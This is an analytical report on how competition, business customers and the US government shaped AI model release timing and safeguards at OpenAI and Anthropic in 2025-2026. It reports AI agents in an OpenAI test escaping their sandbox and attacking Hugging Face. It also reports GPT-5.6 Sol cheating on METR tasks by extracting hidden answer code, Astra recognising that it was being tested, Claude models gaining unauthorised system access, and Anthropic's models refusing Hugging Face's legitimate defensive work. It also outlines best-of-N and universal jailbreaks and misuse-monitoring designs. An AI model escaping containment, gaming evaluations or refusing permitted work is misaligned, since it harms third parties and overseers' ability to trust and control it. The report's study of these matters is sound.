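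The projects Altman postponed suggest that he was more worried about losing consumers than business customers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) lists advertising and autonomous AI agents among them. Businesses were already paying for coding agents, and Anthropic was winning many of those sales, so delaying agents was unlikely to help OpenAI win those customers back. ChatGPT's traffic was falling and OpenAI feared losing consumers to Google, according to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*.

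Business customers influenced GPT-5.2 itself more than OpenAI's decision to declare a "code red". Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) reported that OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as its best model for "everyday professional use". OpenAI emphasised tests of legal, financial and programming work. The legal software company Harvey, the note-taking service Notion and the online shopping platform Shopify tried the model before release. Platformer adds that OpenAI had just hired a chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, who was expected to push hard for sales to large companies.

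The code red may not have moved the date by much. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said it helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". The company had been working on the model for many months. Kahn argues that if business customers had tested it for several weeks, OpenAI must have completed it before the memo. But the customers might have had an unfinished version, and OpenAI, accused of rushing, had reason to deny it. Some employees reportedly asked for a later date, so OpenAI probably gave up some further work on the model by going ahead.

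Those employees wanted time to improve the model, and there is no sign that they were asking for more safety tests. Simo said that OpenAI released models only when it was confident that staff had followed its safety procedures. The episode therefore supports a version of the third link in which consumers and a rival push the company to release sooner, but it provides almost no evidence for the fourth link.

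Investors may have added to the pressure. OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion, according to Goldman. Keegan suggests in *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* that Altman feared being unable to pay for $1.4 trillion of deals if ChatGPT fell out of favour. Fear of losing users redirected the company, although Gemini 3 hurt ChatGPT less than Altman had expected. Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI planned to end the code red in January.

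Google had declared its own code red three years earlier, after ChatGPT appeared, and both alarms began with consumer products. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that the company had held back its chatbot because it still had many problems. After ChatGPT won the public's attention, Google released products that generated historically inaccurate images and advice to eat glue.

### Release rules that refer to competitors

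Developers have set some limits on how far competition can speed up their releases. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies, and nine of those policies include conditions for halting a release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework forbids the company to release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, such as biology or hacking, until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

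In April 2025, the month it released o3, OpenAI added a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that field. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's.

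OpenAI's reason is that its own safeguards prevent less harm when a rival model is unprotected. If OpenAI's model refuses to help a criminal with an attack, the criminal can use the rival model instead, so the refusal achieves little. The argument is weaker if the rival model is less capable or harder to get. And if every developer may lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful one, a single careless release could lower standards across the industry. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI judges whether it has met that condition.

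Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy to withdraw a promise to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on without them. OpenAI's clause lets it relax particular safeguards after a particular event, whereas Anthropic, anticipating what others might do, gave up a commitment to pause.

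Both companies justify these rules by citing overall risk rather than lost sales. Any developer could use the same reasoning to continue, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is acting out of concern for safety or for market share.

In September 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no developer had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring AI well enough to continue at full speed for much longer, Kahn reports. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers shared minimum standards, and he wanted outside auditors and governments to make policies like OpenAI's mandatory. But he also thought the need for better defences was a strong argument for training more capable models quickly.

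### The Hugging Face breach and the delay of Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could turn software flaws into working attacks. AI agents in the test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the GPT-5.6 models, and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. OpenAI did not learn of the attack for a week, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026).

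OpenAI paused some of its largest training work for two weeks. It isolated its test systems more strictly and expanded its monitoring, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Its next model, Astra, had no part in the attack. But OpenAI found that Astra could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance, which made it the company's first model at the Critical level. OpenAI delayed the release by some weeks to strengthen its safeguards. This may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

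The delay is the clearest case in OpenAI's record against the third link. OpenAI was trying to sell its models to companies for defence against hackers, and saw these sales as a critical source of revenue, Forlini reports, but it still held back its best model for that work. Competitors didn't wait. Anthropic said its own safeguards made a similar pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios (2026) also reported that Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week of Astra's launch.

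OpenAI's business sales still doubled in the third quarter, so a delay of a few weeks evidently did not prevent growth, at least for a company that had put GPT-5.6 on general sale in July. Sales might have grown even faster with an earlier launch. When Astra came out on September 3, OpenAI gave it first to a limited group of organisations, and paid ChatGPT users got it within days, according to The Next Web (2026).

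The breach also showed how business customers can penalise caution. Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond to the attack, but they refused, apparently because defending against hacking can look much like hacking. Hugging Face turned to an open Chinese model instead. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interfere with some legitimate work too. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers may accept longer testing more readily than frequent refusals, because each refusal interrupts their work.

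More testing before release wouldn't necessarily have protected Hugging Face. The harm happened during a test, so longer testing of a similar kind in the same environment might have increased the danger. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, concluded that release to customers is "no longer the important barrier for harm". The fourth link depends on the assumption that a model does little damage until it goes on sale, which is much less plausible for models that can act on their own.

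### Testers short of time and computing power

In 2026, some outside evaluators had only days to test a new model, down from weeks in the past, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They often had to share a single connection to the model, with a cap on the number of requests, so they could not make full use of even that time.

Good tests have also become expensive. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, was asked to build a harder test of hacking ability using serious, unpublished flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 of them might cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone runs a model. Evaluators also depend on developers' goodwill for access. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said they have to stay on a developer's "good side".

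More testing time would not solve every problem. METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in this way. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained details of the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Leaving those attempts out gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. Another month of the same tests would probably not have settled which number to use.

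METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based partly on other test results that OpenAI supplied. METR had access to the model's private reasoning and to information about incidents inside the company, which outside testers often lack. In return, OpenAI reviewed the text before publication. METR said the review did not change its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

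Evaluators had similar difficulties with Astra. Apollo found references to being tested in the model's reasoning in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest. Because of these references and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that Astra's good behaviour in its tests was not strong evidence either way. OpenAI had delayed the model by weeks, but AISI still did not have enough time to finish testing how well people could monitor Astra while it worked as an agent. A delay improves safety only if the developer uses the time for safety work, and OpenAI seems to have spent much of this one on its own safeguards.

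### Why a shorter test can be as good

OpenAI's reply to the Financial Times had some merit, because computers can do in days what would take people months. Before GPT-5.6 went on general sale, the company used about 700,000 hours of computing on standard AI chips for automated attacks on its safeguards. That would take one chip 80 years, but 10,000 chips could do it in three days. OpenAI reported 200,000 hours for Astra, but that figure covered only part of the work, and OpenAI used more efficient methods, so it doesn't show that the company tested Astra less.

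A simple calculation shows how much faster the tools would have to be. Suppose testers need m days on average to find a particular danger, and are equally likely to find it on any day they are still looking. Their chance of finding it within t days is

1 − e^(−t/m).

If m, the average time needed to find a worrying capability, is 60 days, roughly what it took with GPT-4, six months of testing has a 95% chance of finding it and one week has an 11% chance. Tools that make the search ten times faster raise the one-week figure to 69%. The search would have to be about 26 times faster for one week of testing to match six months.

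Automation can probably make up for shorter testing against known kinds of attack, which a program can repeat with millions of variations. It is less likely to do so for dangers nobody has thought of, because people need time with a model to find them. Developers can reduce that risk somewhat by releasing the model to a few customers first and watching what happens. They can also reuse much of their earlier work if a new model differs little from the last one. Two weeks of testing on a small update may therefore leave a larger safety margin than two months on a model with entirely new abilities.

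AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. The method got around the model's safeguards on many different harmful requests. OpenAI said that it fixed the problem and that its own outside testers confirmed the final version blocked the serious attacks they had verified. AISI could not check the final version before OpenAI put it on sale.

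## Claude Fable 5: limited access, general release and the dispute over stored data

The main dispute over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 concerned a safeguard that operated after launch. From June 2026, Anthropic stored business customers' messages to the model and its replies for 30 days to look for misuse. Many customers refused to use the model on those terms. Twelve weeks after the launch, Anthropic announced a different arrangement that it had designed with more than 100 of them.

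### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic kept its model Claude Mythos Preview from general sale because of its skill at hacking. A model that can find an unknown flaw in a bank's software can help the bank repair it or help a thief get in. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected organisations use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems first. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, one of them was FIS, which runs payment and banking systems. Anthropic later extended the programme to India and 14 other countries.

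A head start of this kind lasts only until another company sells a comparable model. Once OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale that April, withholding Mythos Preview protected fewer people and probably cost Anthropic more sales.

### The release of Fable 5

Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 generally available on June 9, 2026, and released Claude Mythos 5 to approved partners the same day. The two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards, particularly for hacking and biology, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. When a request falls into a high-risk field, the service blocks Fable 5's answer and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) says the shared model can find "nation-state zero days", meaning unknown flaws of the kind governments use for spying.

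The two-tier launch makes time to release harder to measure. Limited access to Mythos 5 and general sale of Fable 5 began on the same day. The earlier weeks of limited access were for Mythos Preview, so they don't count as testing time for Fable 5, although Anthropic presumably learned from them.

Anthropic said the new safeguards let it share the model more broadly, but they don't explain why it did so in June. Aragon Research's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5 with Stringent Guardrails* suggests that Anthropic wanted the top of the business market and was preparing to list its shares, which made selling its best technology "a financial necessity". That seems too strong for a company with Anthropic's cash reserves, but it still had good reason to want the sales, and GPT-5.5 had been competing for them since April.

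Anthropic probably would not have attached the storage rule if its main aim had been to please business customers. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, the company predicted in an August risk report that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule, and that it might lose business unless competitors adopted a similar one. Most likely, demand and competition made Anthropic want to sell the model, and the safeguards made it willing to. No public evidence connects the release date to a particular customer or rival.

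The storage rule may have brought the release forward. A supplier that can monitor for misuse after launch and cut off the people responsible can accept more uncertainty before launch. This is similar to selling software first and fixing it later, but with monitoring instead of patches. If Anthropic reasoned this way, customers who weakened the monitoring would remove part of its justification for selling the model.

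### The shutdown in June

Fable 5 was on sale only briefly. Before the end of June, Anthropic blocked access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under orders from the US government and later called the shutdown "a misunderstanding", according to TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*. Crosman (2026), in *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger*, reported on July 1 that the model was coming back with more safeguards.

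Crosman's example of an added safeguard is that requests triggering security controls fall back to Opus 4.8. But Aragon Research had described the same fallback as part of the launch, so Anthropic probably extended it in some way.

The government's order caused the interruption, and neither customers nor the dispute over stored data played a visible part. It is less clear what officials feared. The added safeguards suggest a concern about misuse, while Anthropic's word "misunderstanding" suggests it thought officials were mistaken about something. In the same month, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Within a few weeks, the government had therefore changed when both companies could sell their newest models, regardless of customer demand.

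### What Anthropic stored and why

The rule covered the prompts and outputs of all "Mythos-class" models on every platform that sold them. Consumers saw no change because Anthropic already stored their conversations. The rule did affect organisations with zero data retention, a contract term under which the supplier doesn't store the customer's prompts or the model's outputs. These customers could keep using older models as before, but to use Fable 5 they had to turn on storage for at least one workspace, a separate area of their account. Otherwise they got an error message, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

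Under zero retention, software checks each request as it arrives and then discards it. Anthropic argued that some attacks show up only across many requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request until one gets through. If a filter that judges each request separately blocks 99.5% of these variations, an attacker who sends 500 still has a 92% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92).

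Espionage and extortion are harder to spot, because each step may look like ordinary work. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and attackers make a certain kind of request 1.5 times as often as honest users do. If each such request counts as independent evidence, the odds that a user who has made n of them is an attacker are

1.5ⁿ / 9,999.

One request raises the probability to only 0.015%, but 20 requests raise it to 25% and 30 raise it to 95%. Software that keeps no record of earlier requests never estimates it at more than 0.015%.

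There is a reasonable case for storing conversations for some time. If a supplier kept only a running score for each user and deleted the text, nobody could check whether the score was right, or reread early requests once later ones had revealed their purpose. Anthropic argued for keeping conversations "for a meaningful period", but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the company never explained why the period should be 30 days.

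Anthropic also had evidence of the threat. It reported attempts at fraud and sophisticated hacking, some using login details stolen from business customers. Requests made with a stolen key look normal individually. The model itself could also pose a threat, and on July 30 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

Under the June terms, Anthropic's staff could open a stored conversation only if software had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers read these conversations with tools that prevented copying, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required otherwise.

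A later version of the same article, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, is somewhat looser. It drops the word "serious" and gives content flagged for "potential harm" as one example of when human review can occur. Anthropic can also now keep any flagged conversation beyond the 30 days, and its general policy allows it to keep flagged material for up to two years.

### Why customers refused

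In the best-known response, Microsoft stopped its employees from choosing Fable 5 in the internal version of GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant, while its lawyers examined the storage terms. Kanchwala (2026), in *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, explains that Microsoft handles sensitive customer data and its own secret code, and that other Claude models stayed available because they ran under zero retention. Microsoft kept selling Fable 5 to customers through GitHub Copilot and its cloud platform. The two policies were largely consistent, since each customer could decide for itself how to handle its own data.

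For many companies the obstacle was contractual. A business that lets a new supplier store its data may have to notify all its customers, change its contracts with them and audit how the supplier keeps the data. Some companies must also follow rules about who may see certain documents, such as privileged legal papers, drug-safety reports and financial information that is not yet public. Those rules might not allow a reviewer at Anthropic to see the documents, even if the reviewer was trustworthy.

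Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, goes further and says that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. This overstates the legal problem, because the GDPR protects personal data, not trade secrets, and lets companies use outside suppliers under suitable contracts. Anthropic's statement that many regulated companies "found it difficult" to use models with data retention seems more accurate.

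Secrecy mattered outside regulated industries as well. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test for AI, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions. Stored data can also leak or end up in court. In the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero retention because it had never held their data. A promise not to misuse the data would not have given them the same protection.

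Help Net Security concludes that customers objected to who was doing the monitoring, not to monitoring itself. Large companies already monitor their own staff for insider threats, and a bank whose login details have been stolen wants to know about it.

### Price, storage and the slow uptake of Fable 5

Fable 5 sold less well than a new flagship model might have. In August 2026, it accounted for about 11% of what businesses in Ramp's data spent with Anthropic. Chang (2026) also cites Ramp's data and reports in *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum* that OpenAI was gaining ground in business spending at the time.

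It is tempting to blame the storage rule, but the rule directly affected only customers with zero retention. Suppose those customers supplied a share z of Anthropic's revenue and bought no Fable 5 at all, while the rest spent a share x of their budgets on it. The overall share is then

x(1 − z) = 11%.

If customers with zero retention supplied a quarter of revenue, other customers were putting only about 15% of their spending into Fable 5, so the model would have sold modestly even without the rule. The rule alone could have cut the share from 30% to 11% only if customers with zero retention supplied 63% of revenue. That seems unlikely among Ramp's customers, whose heaviest spenders are mostly venture-backed technology companies, but it is more plausible among banks and hospitals.

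Price is therefore probably part of the explanation. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Many of Ramp's customers were sensitive to cost, and Anthropic listed price first among customers' complaints.

Customers also had a strong alternative from Anthropic itself. Claude Opus 5, which came out after Fable 5, beat it on five of the seven benchmarks in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Opus 5 scored 52.3% and Fable 5 42.0%. Fable 5's safeguards probably lowered some of its scores, because on certain tests a blocked task counted as zero or went to another model, but customers would have met the same interruptions. Anthropic's storage rule did not cover Opus 5, so a bank could use it and keep zero retention.

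Anthropic evidently thought the storage rule was losing it sales. Besides the warning in its August risk report, the company mentioned customers' objections to stored Fable data in its October prospectus. But a prospectus lists every risk that might matter to investors, so the mention is weak evidence of how much revenue was at stake.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 on September 1, it improved the model, cut one of its prices, relaxed the storage rule and loosened some filters all at once, so the launch does not show which cause mattered more. The base price stayed the same, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported, but the price of rereading text that the model had already processed fell by 75%. Anthropic estimated that this would make typical work 25% cheaper and heavy use of agents up to 45% cheaper. Those savings imply that rereading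 had made up a third of the typical bill and up to 60% of the bill for heavy use of agents.

A fair comparison would look at purchases of Fable 5 before September by customers with zero-retention contracts and similar customers without them. If customers without the contracts bought much more, the storage rule was the main reason for low sales to those with them. If both groups bought little, the main reason was price, the shutdown or Opus 5.

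### OpenAI's offer and Anthropic's change of course

On August 19, OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention on its most capable models and previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for misuse across related requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions that some recent models had required customers to let their supplier keep sensitive content. It doesn't name Anthropic, but Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) explicitly compared the two companies. A day later, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its retention requirement, and Anthropic announced the details on September 1.

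Anthropic must have begun working on the change before OpenAI's post, although the order of events makes it look as if OpenAI forced it. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, which includes security chiefs from the largest US banks, spent months on the design. OpenAI's post could have affected little more than the timing of the announcement.

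Competition probably mattered in a more general way. Throughout the summer, a customer who disliked Anthropic's terms could buy a strong model with zero retention from OpenAI. If every developer had stored data for 30 days, customers could have complained but couldn't have switched to a developer with better terms. OpenAI's promise has limits, though, because OpenAI reserves the right in its documentation for programmers to make particular models ineligible for zero retention.

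Anthropic also changed its filters in response to customers' complaints. It said the new cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.1 blocked 60% fewer harmless requests than before. Elsewhere in the same announcement, it said total interventions per session in Claude Code had fallen by about 60%, which is a different measure because some of the earlier interventions may have been justified. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that let customers use Fable to find software flaws, though not to write attacks that exploit them.

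Anthropic relaxed this rule as the underlying model became better at hacking than any it had released before. The change was not necessarily reckless, because defenders have to find flaws before they can fix them, and Anthropic commissioned two outside organisations to test the new filters. But it is a second case, along with the storage rule, of a safeguard on a frontier model changing because buyers objected.

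### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

The new arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), keeps the monitoring but changes where the data is stored. The Stack points out that customers must still store their conversations where Anthropic's systems can check them.

A bank that uses Fable for programming, for example, sends requests to the model as before, and a record of each request and reply goes into storage the bank controls, such as its own account with Amazon or Google. According to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy after the transfer. The bank decides who may open the files and keeps a log of who opens them.

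The bank can also encrypt the records with its own keys. This protects them from a thief who copies the files, but not from the monitoring software, which has to decrypt the text to read it. EFS promises only that the company's employees can't see the data, which *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* distinguishes from a promise that the company's systems can't see it.

Automated systems then search a rolling window of recent conversations for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological weapons or hacking tools, or the use of stolen login details. If the bank buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock or the version that Google manages, the cloud company runs this monitoring itself. Anthropic has not disclosed the window's length. An attacker who knew it could spread out the steps of a plan so that few appeared in the same window.

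When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a report called a Safety Case. The report contains no prompts or replies, and nobody at Anthropic reads the conversations. The bank's security staff look up the flagged conversations in their own storage and decide whether they show an attack, a harmless experiment or an agent exceeding its instructions. They then report back to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026).

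| | Earlier zero retention | 30-day rule | EFS | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where conversations sit | Nowhere after the reply, unless flagged | With Anthropic, or in Amazon's or Google's cloud | In the customer's cloud account | With the customer, or encrypted at OpenAI |
| Who holds the keys | Not applicable | Anthropic or the cloud company, with an option for some customers to use their own | The customer, if it chooses | The customer |
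| Checks across requests | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who reviews alerts | Anthropic | Approved reviewers at Anthropic | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, while OpenAI sees the type and severity |

Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud company for storage and data transfer. These costs are small for text. A trillion tokens a year would cost $10 million at Fable's input price and, at four bytes a token, take up about four terabytes. A 30-day window would hold about 330 gigabytes, which costs roughly $10 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices.

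Staff to check the alerts cost far more. Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 sessions a day and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand. If each false alarm takes half an hour to check, the company needs five hours of skilled work a day, including weekends. Help Net Security warns security managers that they must now provide the staff for this work.

Customers lose some features too. Under EFS they can't submit large batches of requests for later processing or run agents on Anthropic's managed service. If they use their own encryption keys, Fable can't guarantee answers in a fixed format, which many programs rely on. Anthropic also reserves the right in its documentation to keep flagged material for up to two years, even under zero-retention arrangements. That seems hard to reconcile with a system in which the customer holds the only copy.

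Large customers nonetheless praised the design. "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection," said Munish Kumar Sharma, Wells Fargo's security chief. Anthropic chose which endorsements to publish, and many came from companies that had helped design the system. The endorsements are good evidence that EFS met those buyers' needs, but they concern custody of data and don't show how many attacks the system catches.

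### The temporary exemption and the position since November

EFS was not ready when Anthropic announced it. In the meantime, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention. Filters still checked each request, but for these customers Anthropic gave up the stored record on which it had based its case for the 30-day rule.

The public beta of EFS opened on November 23, when the exemption had been in place for twelve weeks. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the exemption covers customers' own internal business applications, and Anthropic can withdraw it, for example in response to misuse. Makers of some products built on Claude can extend the exemption to their own business customers under terms they negotiate with Anthropic.

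Anthropic's threat report that September described the kind of operation that stored data should help to catch. An AI agent had attacked about 50 organisations, handed tasks to other agents and kept stolen login details between sessions. Pogorelec's account does not connect the operation to an exempt customer. If a similar attack had come through an exempt customer, Anthropic would have had only the filters on individual requests to stop it.

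Anthropic still stores data for 30 days by default, and it applied the rule to Fable 5.2 on November 9. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) is therefore a more accurate headline than Willing's in September, which said Anthropic was dropping the storage requirement. Customers who want EFS must apply, and Anthropic's form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, says that applying does not guarantee access. Companies that buy Claude through Microsoft's platform were still waiting for EFS when the beta opened.

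Large regulated companies therefore got different terms from everyone else. A small clinic or law firm may have equally strict duties of confidentiality, but unless Anthropic accepts it as eligible, the firm or clinic must either allow its data to be stored or use another model.

### Did buyers weaken the safeguard?

Anthropic had said that it needed stored data to detect the most sophisticated misuse, but it then sold the same models, and a stronger one, to exempt customers without storing their data, at least temporarily. The risk was probably lower than for the general public, because Anthropic chose who was eligible and most were presumably established companies. But stolen logins were one of the threats Anthropic had described, and established companies can have their logins stolen too.

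EFS itself is harder to judge. It moved work to customers, who now store the data and investigate the alerts. That could improve detection, because a bank's staff can check whether the employee whose login sent the requests was on holiday, which a reviewer at Anthropic couldn't easily do. The system also looks for agents that exceed their instructions, and the customer knows best what those instructions were.

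The new design has two likely weaknesses. An alert sent to the customer does little good if the customer is the attacker or its security team is too busy to read it. A criminal who uses logins stolen from five companies also leaves only part of the evidence in each company's storage. Anthropic originally wanted to compare activity across accounts, and to do that EFS would need some way to connect records that five companies control.

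The share of attacks EFS stops depends heavily on how often customers' staff act on flags, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the software flags 80% of attacks under either system, and Anthropic's reviewers acted on 95% of those flags under the old rule. The old rule then stopped 76% of attacks. EFS stops 56% if customers act on 70% of flags, and about 79%, slightly more than the old rule, if they act on 99%.

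Wider use could also increase harm. Many of the companies that gained access through EFS had previously refused Fable 5, so attackers could not have misused it through their accounts. If EFS doubles use and attacks rise in proportion, there would be 200 attempted attacks for every 100 under the old rule. At a 70% response rate, 88 would succeed, compared with 24 under the old rule. Even at 99%, about 42 would succeed. Outsiders could therefore suffer more harm even if monitoring is just as good for each customer. Except for those who were also customers, they had no part in the design.

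Anthropic could settle much of this by running the same simulated attacks through single-request filters, the 30-day system and EFS, including attacks spread over several weeks and several companies. It could then compare the share of attacks detected, the time to detection and the number of false alarms. It would also need to know how many Safety Cases customers open within a day and how many real attacks they report. By late August, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published an independent audit of its design.

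The exemption also allows a comparison between customers who used Fable with zero retention from September to November and those who remained under the 30-day rule. Anthropic could count the attacks from each group's accounts that it had missed and later learned about from victims, police or other companies, then compare the rates after allowing for differences in size and industry. If the rate was higher among exempt customers, the exemption reduced safety. If the rates were similar, either the stored data had added little or there were too few attacks to tell.

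## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and government purchasing rules

Large companies got Anthropic to change its data-storage rule mainly by refusing to buy. In early 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. When Anthropic refused, the government tried to cut it off from every federal agency and defence contractor. The resulting lawsuits made public much of a negotiation that would normally have stayed private.

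### The contract and the two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting for a Top Secret clearance, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). National security users had their own models, Claude Gov, with looser terms than the commercial version. Those terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person directing them.

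Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts or block a forbidden request. Software scored the prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, so it relied on the military to follow the contract.

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a platform meant for the Pentagon's three million military and civilian staff. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On January 9, the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy that extended the demand to every supplier. It gave officials 180 days to start putting "any lawful use" into all contracts for AI services.

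On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could let someone sabotage or spy on government systems. Alternatively, it might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits, on the grounds that the company was essential to national security. Amodei refused on February 26.

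### The designation and its cost

The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 4, Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo justified the designation, told Amodei in an e-mail about the draft contract that "we are very close here".

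The Pentagon bought too little from Anthropic to force the change by withholding its own money. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 2% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 and 0.15% of its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But Anthropic told the court that the designation and the ban on contractors, if both stood in full, could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", which is at least 20 times the agreement's yearly value.

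A threat this large could influence developers that sell little to the military. If a developer thinks keeping a limit carries a 10% chance of a designation that would cost it $2 billion, the expected cost is $200 million, twice what the Pentagon agreement could bring in each year.

### Who should decide what the military does with AI

The government's main argument is that elected officials and their appointees should decide, within the law, how the country fights. Voters can remove a president who misuses AI, but not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. The institute accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful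 operations".

Michael also described a practical worry for the Pentagon, saying Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

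Amodei agreed publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic also believed that AI allowed forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

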